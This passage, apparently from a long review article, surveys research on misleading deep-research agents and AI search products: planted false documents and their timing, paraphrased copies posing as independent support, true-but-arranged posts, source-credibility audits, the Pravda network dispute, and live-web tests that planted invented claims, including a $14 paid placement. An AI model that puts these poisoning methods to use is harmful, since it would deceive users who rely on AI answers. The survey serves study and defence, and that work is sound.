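The false document in *DRNoise* states its answer directly, while the agent has to assemble the true answer from chains of records. A false page on the web may not have this advantage. The researchers measured its effect by replacing one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer. GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The very large drops in score therefore apply to questions that nobody has answered in one place, which are common in due diligence and investigative work but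 less so in everyday searches. Even with the report, 29 of 81 answers were wrong, although the true and false answers were now both stated directly and the remaining chain of records supported only the true one.

A closed collection also makes the attacker's job easier. The false document answers the exact question, and in the run the researchers examined, the search returned it for all 100 tasks. On the web, it would have to outrank competing pages for queries the attacker can't predict. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* reports a similar conditional figure from a Cornell Tech study. When the agents retrieved an altered page, invented entities appeared in 38% to 51% of reports.

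In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents under conditions closer to ordinary use. They took 100 tasks from a public benchmark of long research reports and added false documents to the results of a real web search. They ran two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. No report endorsed the false conclusion as its own when no document was planted, but 54.7% did on average when one was.

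The timing of the false documents affected adoption far more than their rank. Adoption was between 64% and 67% whether the documents were at the top of the search results, at the bottom or spread out. It was 40.5% when they arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, leaving it little chance to find a refutation.

Some of the false conclusions, such as those about a made-up method, would be hard to refute by searching. Few pages will point out that the method does not exist, whereas many may contradict a wrong date. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all classified as misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, yet they adopted the false conclusions while doing research. In DeerFlow, a general instruction to verify evidence lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model,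 to 37–57%.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, with its live search on. They uploaded the false documents because they had no way to insert them into Google's search results. With one document uploaded, 27% of reports adopted the false content, and with three, 54% did. The test shows that access to the live web does not reliably correct a false document, but it does not measure how often the product would find one through search.

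Both studies varied the apparent source of the false claim. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 deferred to an anonymous forum post in 54.3% of cases, compared with 84.0% for the trade review and 82.7% for an official audit report. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the source may not account for the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues found average adoption of 61.0% for documents from prestigious institutions and 46.2% for those from obscure ones. Format had a larger effect, with adoption of 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Gemini Deep Research was more selective, adopting 54% of conclusions from prestigious institutions and only 8% from obscure ones. This selectivity offers little protection against someone who makes up the institution, as the researchers did.

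The models in *DRNoise* are no longer current, and a stronger model won't necessarily do better. Of the three models Zhu and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest general capability score. It also had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker and the second highest in DeerFlow.

### Copies that pass for independent support

An attacker can also plant the same claim many times. *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that deep research agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Yang and colleagues describe the remedy as a "provenance gate", which looks for pages that share an underlying structure and merges them, so that eight copies count as one.

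The gate reduced the effect, but Yang and colleagues report two limits. It depends on the copies sharing a template, so an attacker who varies the structure as well as the words could get past it. It also acts only on pages the agent has already retrieved, so it cannot bring back a page that the copies have crowded out of the results. The gate might also merge honest pages, such as reports from two laboratories that fill in the same form.

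Studies disagree about whether planting more copies of a false document makes an attack more effective. This may be because extra copies crowd out the true document when a search returns few results. In the Wikipedia test, each search returned only three passages. The Qwen agent retrieved the true passage in 52.6% of runs with one false copy and 20.1% with eight, and its deference rose as retrieval of the true passage fell. In the open-source frameworks that Zhu and colleagues tested, each search returned ten results, and extra documents made little difference. Average adoption was 54.7% with one planted document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. An attacker may therefore need many copies only when the agent sees few results.

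Copies can also inflate a model's confidence. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), adding reports with the same origin made combined estimates increasingly overconfident without a comparable gain in accuracy. A method given information about which reports shared an origin stayed close to calibrated. One small model produced the reports from synthetic documents.

Repetition also wastes searches. *GraphEcho* (2026) tested agents that explore a network of linked evidence. When the researchers added redundant paths to the same source, all the agents without special training spent more of their exploration on parts of the network they had already visited.

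### Hearsay passed from one agent to the next

The copies in these experiments do not show their common origin. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice a common origin when the pages reveal it. They gave each model five pages directly, without a search, about an invented fact, such as the claim that Veramoor was founded in 1204. All the pages agreed, but their citations led back to one weak source, which in the Veramoor example was an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. In another version, one page had an editor's note warning that the figure was unverified. In the matched controls, at least two independent primary records supported the claim.

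The table gives the percentage of answers that presented the claim as established, for eight of the twelve models.

| Model | One weak origin | One weak origin, with a warning | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| o3 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
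| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

The newer models do much better here than the older ones, mostly without being cautious about everything, although Sonnet also withheld full acceptance from a fifth of the well-supported claims. Claude Opus drafted the scenarios and GPT-5.5 screened them. This could have favoured both, but the same models did well when other models wrote the scenarios.

In a stricter version of the test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages had one origin or two. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still distinguished sharply between the two cases, but Haiku and Sonnet presented most of the single-origin claims as established. Those two models' low rates in the table must therefore come from how unreliable the original source sounded. This makes the rates less reassuring, because someone planting a false claim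 can make its source sound reliable.

Another test used a simple chain of hearsay, in which a witness told a second source, who told a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model had to say how each source knew the fact. Four models made no mistakes, but GPT-4o mini labelled 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand testimony, even when the prompt listed who had told whom.

Multi-agent research systems can introduce further errors when one model reads the pages and another writes the answer from its notes. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it judged 97 of the 100 weak-origin claims correctly. But 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

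Giving models the verdict helped more than giving them the information behind it. The worst-performing model still presented 22 of 30 weak-origin claims as established when it had a full map of the citations, but none when it had the verdict. Four OpenAI models had done badly when they read the pages themselves, but made no errors on 400 weak-origin claims and 384 controls once they received a briefing and a correct verdict. A wrong verdict could presumably spread just as efficiently.

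Agents can lose the same information when they write notes for themselves. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents dropped the hedges from hearsay when they stored it in memory, and that all five models tested then treated it as settled fact. Adding a tag afterwards did not help, so the researchers recommend preserving the uncertainty when the agent first records the claim. This result seems to conflict with the success of the labels in *LaunderBench*, though a verdict on a claim may be harder to overlook than a remark about its status. Some models do respond to a remark about origin, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Metales and colleagues told it that several reports came from one wire story.

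### Misleading an agent with true statements

An attacker can mislead an agent using only true statements, so even an agent that checked every statement against a primary record could reach a false conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a simulated social media feed about six real news events. For each of 1,090 rumours, GPT-4.1 mini selected true fragments of information, arranged them into posts that hinted at the rumour without asserting it as fact, and checked the posts against the source material. An agent first summarised the feed without knowing which rumour was the target, and then judged whether the feed supported that rumour.

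Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. The agent concluded he died first, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In a feed about the siege of a Sydney café, a count of 13 people became 13 hostages.

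Much of the success depended on how the posts were arranged. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single model wrote the feed from one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50% even with extra reviewers, both when five agents voted and when a judge read their reports alongside the feed. The reviewers had all read the same posts, so their errors were far from independent.

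These rates overstate how often the agents came to believe something false, because a rumour in this dataset is an unverified claim that may turn out to be true. The agents also judged whether the feed supported the rumour, which is a weaker commitment than asserting that the rumour is true. The claim that all the posts were truthful rests on checks by GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

True statements can also mislead agents in other ways. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's, and agents adopted that answer. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes how a single true, properly sourced caveat can reverse a correct decision if the model gives it more weight than the findings it qualifies.

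An agent can select documents in a misleading way even without an attacker. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that early evidence affects an agent's later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops. Its report may then summarise those documents faithfully but support a different conclusion from the evidence as a whole. Checking the report against its citations would not reveal the problem.

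Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim without relying on the reader's own assumptions. Telling the agents the result raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 points. The check suits simple claims, such as a count or a name, which made up about three-quarters of the rumours. In *DRNoise*, however, it would favour the false answer, because the planted document directly supports that answer and no single record states the correct one.

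## Audits of the sources that AI search products cite

Researchers audit public AI search products from the outside by asking them many questions, recording the answers and the pages they cite, and comparing those pages with ordinary search results or with ratings of their publishers. Audits test real products and real pages, but they can't hold the rest of the web fixed as the planted-document experiments do.

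### Overlap with ordinary search results

Google's AI Overviews often cite pages that a person using ordinary search would be unlikely to see. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared ordinary Google search with several AI systems on 4,706 queries in September 2025. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were outside Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were outside the top hundred.

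*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that 52% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first ten links on Google's first page, almost the same share as in the earlier audit. The study obtained 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Only 29.8% of the cited domains were missing from the whole first page, but a first page in this data had about 32 links, half of them to social media and video platforms.

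Google's own products also cite different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. It compared their lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. AI Overviews and ordinary search results had an average similarity of 0.18, equivalent to two lists of ten pages sharing three. AI Overviews and Gemini averaged 0.11, equivalent to sharing two, although both run on Gemini models.

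Low overlap with Google's ranking does not by itself mean that an AI search product chose its sources badly. In a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's than with those of either of Google's AI products.

However, the AI products rely less on famous websites. Grossman and colleagues found that the first source cited came from one of the 1,000 most popular domains in 52.7% of ordinary searches, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers. This gives small publishers a better chance of a prominent citation, and probably also helps people who set up websites to deceive.

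AI search products can cite different sources and still give similar answers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Baidu's AI overviews in Chinese with Google's in Chinese and English. Answers to matched queries were close in meaning, with median similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.81 out of 1, but the three sets of cited domains overlapped little. Kirsten and colleagues likewise found that AI answers covered about as many of the relevant concepts as the top ten ordinary search results.

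### Variation between runs

Repeating a question can change the sources cited, even when nothing else has changed. Schulte and colleagues repeated their 32 Swiss-German consumer questions over about 45 days. The Jaccard similarity between the sources cited on consecutive days averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. They take a value of 0.35 to mean that roughly 65% of sources change each day. This overstates the turnover, since two lists of ten sources with that similarity share about five.

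When they repeated the questions within 24 hours, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.43, so most of the daily variation seems to be randomness in the products. Over longer periods, real change becomes visible. In the audit by Grossman and colleagues, two simultaneous runs of AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.66, or about eight shared pages out of ten. Two runs that Kirsten and colleagues made about two months apart had a similarity of 0.18, or about three pages out of ten. For ordinary Google results, the figures were 0.78 and 0.45, or about nine pages and six. The two audits used different queries, so the comparison is rough, but randomness alone can't explain such a large drop for AI Overviews.

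Trivial changes in wording also affect the list of sources. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. The table shows rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. The figures for identical queries come from a separate sample of 100.

| Product | Identical query, run twice | Query with a trivial edit |
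|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

AI Overviews lost the most. Gemini barely changed, but its sources already varied so much between identical runs that an edit could hardly make them less consistent.

This randomness makes small tests of visibility unreliable. According to Martinez, the Swiss study suggests seven or eight repetitions per question as a starting point, but he recommends repeating until the margin of error is small enough for the purpose. If a product cites a page in 30% of its answers, a publisher who asks eight times has a 6% chance of seeing no citation. Even after 100 runs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Someone who rewrites a page and checks a few answers before and after could easily mistake random variation for an improvement. *Ask Again* (2026)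 therefore recommends that GEO experiments use many prompts and measure each one before and after the change.

AI search products sometimes reverse their answers when a question is repeated. Kirsten and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart, with the models' randomness set to its minimum where possible. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed between yes, no and mixed. For instance, an AI Overview first said correctly that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said that it does. A language model classified the answers, so some of the changes may be classification errors. The most stable system, GPT-4o with optional search, seldom cited anything, so its consistency may come from answering mostly from memory.

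### Ratings of the publishers

Researchers usually rate the publisher rather than the individual page because they have thousands of citations to judge. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-5, Perplexity, and Alibaba's Qwen Chat. They used 100 claims about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs that fact-checkers had examined. They put each claim into six prompts, three written as if by a user who wanted to check it and three as if by a user who believed it.

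The researchers rated the cited domains mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for factual accuracy. They also counted government sites and research publications as credible, treated social media as mixed, and left out domains without a rating. By this standard, the share of credible sources was 71.4% for GPT-5, 75.2% for GPT-4o, 80.0% for Qwen Chat and 86.3% for Perplexity.

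Most of the remaining sources were of intermediate credibility, and only 0.7% to 2.3% were of low credibility. But the choice of claims probably makes the products look better than they are. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their sites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. A model would have no such pages to cite on a question that nobody has checked.

GPT-5 automatically switched to longer reasoning in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. Longer reasoning may have improved its selection of sources, but the questions that triggered it may also have differed from the rest.

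Xu and colleagues rated the sources cited in AI Overviews on a finer scale, which combines several expert and crowd ratings of news domains into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters gets 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Whether the overviews' sources scored better than ordinary search results depended on how many of those results the researchers included.

| Ordinary results included | Mean score, ordinary results | Mean score, AI Overview sources |
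|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three links | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five links | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten links | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The paper's main finding, that AI Overviews cite more credible domains, comes from comparing them with the whole page of results. The overviews look much better in that comparison because they cite social media and video platforms far less often. They look slightly worse than the top three links, which people are most likely to read.

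An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues suggest that their result differs because the earlier study's rating categories were too coarse. That is probably not the main reason, because their result persisted when they switched to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Aral and colleagues had also used. Differences in the queries or in the ordinary results each study counted seem a more likely explanation.

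Grossman and colleagues also used Media Bias/Fact Check, but only for questions about what individual US politicians are known for. Sources with medium or low credibility made up 10.6% of ordinary search results, 11.4% of AI Overview sources and 15.0% of Gemini's sources. Gemini's higher share may be partly due to publishers opting out. The researchers identified 21 well-known publications, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited in their main test, and all 21 had instructed Google not to use their pages for Gemini. In an audit that counts only citations, the absence of these publications would look like poor judgment by the model.

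All of these ratings tend to omit the sites an attacker would most likely use. About half of the sources on politicians and 60% of those in AI Overviews had a rating. A website set up last month to promote a camera would have none, so the calculation would exclude it. The ratings also apply to whole domains, so a careful article and a careless one on the same site get the same rating.

### Support for individual claims

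Citing a credible source helps little if the source doesn't support the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 89.0% of the claims as adequately supported, 7.0% as not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% as contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% as ones on which the cited pages conflicted. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but its source described a flyby without an orbit.

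The 11.0% failure rate is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video platforms, which might have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims from weather reports were also wrongly marked as failed, because forecast pages often changed before the researchers saved them. The checker agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

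Xu and colleagues found that source quality and the accuracy of the claims were largely independent, so choosing more reputable publishers would not by itself remove unsupported claims. An answer can also accurately repeat an unreliable page. Vykopal and colleagues report that Qwen Chat rarely cited sources of low credibility, but when it cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in its answer.

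### AI-written sources

Some of the pages that AI search products cite were written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four products. They managed to extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram labelled about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

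The researchers regard 16% as a lower bound. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. False alarms probably explain only a small share of the 3,056 flagged pages. A perfect score on 200 human texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would account for roughly 240 of them. However, those human texts all dated from before 2022, and Pangram may do worse on current pages that people wrote and then polished with AI.

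*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 38.9% of its references in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The type of question explains some of the difference from Allaham and Diakopoulos's 7.3%. In January, the share was 41.1% for what the paper calls "entity" prompts and 20.6% for "editorial" ones. But even the lower share is almost three times Allaham and Diakopoulos's, so neither estimate reliably describes ChatGPT's citations in general.

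A page written by AI can still be reliable. The flagged pages included some on a US government archive of medical papers and on a United Nations site. They also included 28 from a fact-checking site that describes itself as AI-powered and warns that its accuracy is imperfect. The detector gives both kinds of page the same label, so these audits measure how often products cite AI-written text, not how often that text is wrong.

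### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network's real audience was probably AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

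In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and did neither in 18.22%. In 56 answers, they linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

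Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question a total of eight times per chatbot across two countries, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

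Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: an "innocent" one that asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one that assumed it was true, and a "malign" one meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and required the answer to begin with yes or no. For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it.

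Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 10% of its answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 60% to malign ones. Its overall rate would be 33% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 10% in a test with only neutral prompts. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would apply to a user who just wants to know whether something is true.

The prompts can't explain everything, however. NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots said yes based on a staged video. Scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while the reply counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Three of the reply's 13 questions were about well-known stories that major news outlets had already debunked. Five others retested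 NewsGuard's claims after its report was published, when at least one more web page debunked them.

The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and the 450 from only 15 false claims, so a few unusual topics could shift either result considerably.

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported a rate between these two figures. In its study of a sanctioned Russian outlet, 16.6% of answers repeated or legitimised the outlet's narratives. Legitimising a narrative is a broader standard than confirming a false claim, but that difference alone would not close the gap with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. In their study, about ten more answers cited Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports" without supporting the claim, and counting those would raise their rate to only about 7%.

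### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause, attributing most of the Pravda citations to data voids. These are queries that few reliable pages address, so whoever publishes first supplies the answer. They argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

Citations of Pravda sites were concentrated in answers about obscure claims. None of the 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited a Pravda site. The sites appeared in 14 of the 160 answers about NewsGuard's claims and in 20 of the 160 answers about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as a supposed set of 13 Pentagon biological laboratories in Armenia.

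This is good evidence that the network has little influence where reliable coverage exists. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propaganda campaign can publish the false pages that searches find when a data void leaves few reliable ones. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such voids, but think it unlikely here because the network republishes everything, including stories that the mainstream media cover. However, a publisher that produces millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

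Other writers treat data voids as part of the tactic. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, describes how a false story can saturate fringe websites until AI systems pick it up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes suspected grooming as an attempt to target data voids.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the network is the problem, search products can block its sites, although NewsGuard warns that new ones keep appearing and that the same stories are available elsewhere. If the void is the problem, another publisher can fill it after the first is blocked, so someone has to publish a reliable answer. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do this in advance and warn users when a query has few good results. Nobody can publish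 a reliable answer for every false detail, because inventing a claim takes much less time than checking one.

### Citation and influence

A citation shows that a product linked to a page, but not that the model treated the page as credible. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers, and Gemini cited none. Gemini would have ranked among the best by that measure, but it supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. The other three chatbots together did so only seven times.

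Chatbots sometimes cite pages whose claims they reject. When NewsGuard asked about a supposed order by Trump to close a US military facility in Greece, one chatbot said there was no definitive evidence for it but still listed three Pravda articles among its sources. A list of citations also doesn't always show which source an answer is based on. Several hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked who had won. An AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the claim that he had won appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account.

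A citation also doesn't guarantee a place in the answer. *Ask Again* found that answers with the same sources, and even the same search query, could still list different items. Martinez argues that properly measuring a page's contribution would require generating the answer with and without it. Researchers can do this in their own test systems, but they can't remove a single page from a public product's search results.

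Audits also can't separate the model's judgment from the search engine's. If 80% of the pages a search returned were credible, a model that picked among them at random would score about 80%. Perplexity's high score may therefore reflect a better model, a stricter search index or a list of approved sites. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to know which pages the model read but did not cite.

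Finally, AI search products change without notice. Vykopal and colleagues counted an average of 20 sources per conversation for ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025, Allaham and Diakopoulos counted 14.7 per answer, and Jiang and colleagues counted 6.5 for the later GPT-5.5 Instant. The questions and counting methods differed, so these figures don't establish a trend. But a change in how many sources a product displays can change a publisher's citation count even if the model's assessment of its pages stays the same. A publisher that lost citations when ChatGPT's citation numbers dropped in autumn 2026 could not conclude that its pages had become less convincing.

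## Tests that publish invented claims on the live web

Some researchers publish an invented claim on the real web and then ask AI search products about it. Unlike most planted-document experiments, this doesn't guarantee that a search can find the false page. It also helps show where an answer came from, which audits can't do. If a made-up name or number that existed nowhere else turns up in an answer, it almost certainly came from the researchers' pages.

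The largest such test, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in China, covers ten products. Four belong mainly to the English-language web (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI answers) and six mainly to the Chinese-language web (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen).

### Cited websites that anyone can post on

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked each product 120 questions, split equally among shopping, technical documentation, news and opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok gave 52 citations per question, more than a third of the total, while Qwen gave between six and seven.

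Some products rely heavily on a few websites. Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from just 20 domains, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Three of the Chinese products also cited their owners' websites more than other products did. Wenxin, which Baidu owns, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's domains, 13.7 times the share those domains received on other products. Doubao gave 25.9% to the domains of its owner, ByteDance, 13.5 times their share elsewhere. Easier access to the owner's pages might explain these gaps, but reliability can't, because a page is equally reliable whichever product cites it.

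On average, 8.2 of the ten domains each product cited most let ordinary people publish. In April, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 such platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both steps, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them.

Reddit, the most cited domain on both Grok and Google, was harder to use because new accounts need approval points from other users and moderators delete many posts. YouTube, Perplexity's top source, had no apparent limit on uploading videos. These figures are for whole domains, so a citation of YouTube could be to a university's channel rather than an anonymous account.

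### An invented protocol in the answers

The researchers next published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms. Two of the topics were fictional, a keyboard and a method for spacecraft fuel tanks called the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained markers, such as the name of a non-existent institute or a precise made-up figure. The researchers had checked that these markers did not already appear in the products' answers or in web searches. They then asked the products five questions about each topic every day.

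Eight of the ten products, all except Qwen and DeepSeek, cited an article about the protocol within seven days. The table covers each product's responses from the day of its first citation onwards.

| Product | Responses | Cited a planted article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
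| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |

These percentages are high partly because they exclude the two products that never found the articles and, for the other products, the days before they found them. Across all 1,004 responses on the three topics, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

Three of the English-language products, Google, Perplexity and ChatGPT, often cited the articles without repeating their details. Together they cited the articles in 35 of 88 responses, but only four responses contained a marker. A marker doesn't prove that the product accepted the claim, since an answer that quoted the figure and called it unverified would also contain one.

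The test also gave the English-language products fewer chances to find the articles on sites they normally use, because seven of the nine platforms were Chinese and neither of the other two was Reddit.

### The ten-topic replication

To see whether the result depended on one odd topic, Liu and colleagues invented ten more, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park. They published one post about each on YouTube, on the Chinese news portal Sohu and on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Every day for a week, they asked all ten products three questions about each topic. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a marker.

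Citation rates varied widely between products and topics. Products cited the posts at least once in 49 of the 100 combinations of product and topic, and in those 49, 680 of 1,029 responses (66%) cited a post. So a product tended either to cite none of the posts on a topic or to cite them in most of its responses. DeepSeek never cited any of the posts. No product cited the posts about an aroma storage box, apparently because the products misread its name.

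Perplexity, Doubao and Yuanbao cited posts on the most topics. The published results are broken down by topic, not by product, but they still show the minimum number of English-language products that cited certain posts. DeepSeek never cited anything, so at most five Chinese products can have cited posts on any one topic. Eight products cited the posts about an invented photography project, so at least three of the four English-language products did. Seven cited the posts about the snack shop, so at least two English-language products did.

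The other eight topics each had at most six citing products, which could have been five Chinese products and Perplexity. Only two of the ten topics therefore had enough citing products to show that at least one of ChatGPT, Google and Grok cited the planted post. The real number may well be higher, but 32.4% is not an estimate of how often any of those three products would cite a planted post.

### Choosing a platform, adding posts and deleting them

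The choice of platform seems to have mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers chose five little-known travel destinations and wrote two similar articles about each, with conflicting details. They posted one on a platform that the products often cited and the other on a platform that the products rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. On the best of the other platforms, it took 20 posts before any product used one. Within a week, no product had cited any of the 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site.

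Adding articles on a platform the products already cite brings diminishing returns. One Sohu article about an invented topic drew 24 citations from the ten products, two articles drew 61, and 20 drew 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different topic, so some of the variation may come from the topics. ChatGPT never cited these articles, and Google cited only those on the topics with the fewest articles.

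Deleting a page does not immediately remove it from a chatbot's answers. Eleven days after publishing the original 27 articles, the researchers deleted them all. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the protocol on each of the remaining four days of the test, probably from stored copies.

### A $14 purchase

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of GEO or closely related services, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They approached one vendor as researchers who wanted more visibility for a new publication and paid $14 to promote an invented imaging method.

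Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated some of its invented details. The vendor's accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so the cost of building the accounts could apparently be spread over many customers. Posts cost about a dollar each, so faking almost any commercial claim would be worth the money if the claim had a reasonable chance of being repeated. That chance can't be estimated from a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages.

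### A hot-dog ranking and an invented disease

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking from this single page, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, the products seemed to take it more seriously for a while. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his results.

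The products probably found the page through search. Their answers changed within a day, so training is an unlikely explanation, despite the title of Schneier's post.

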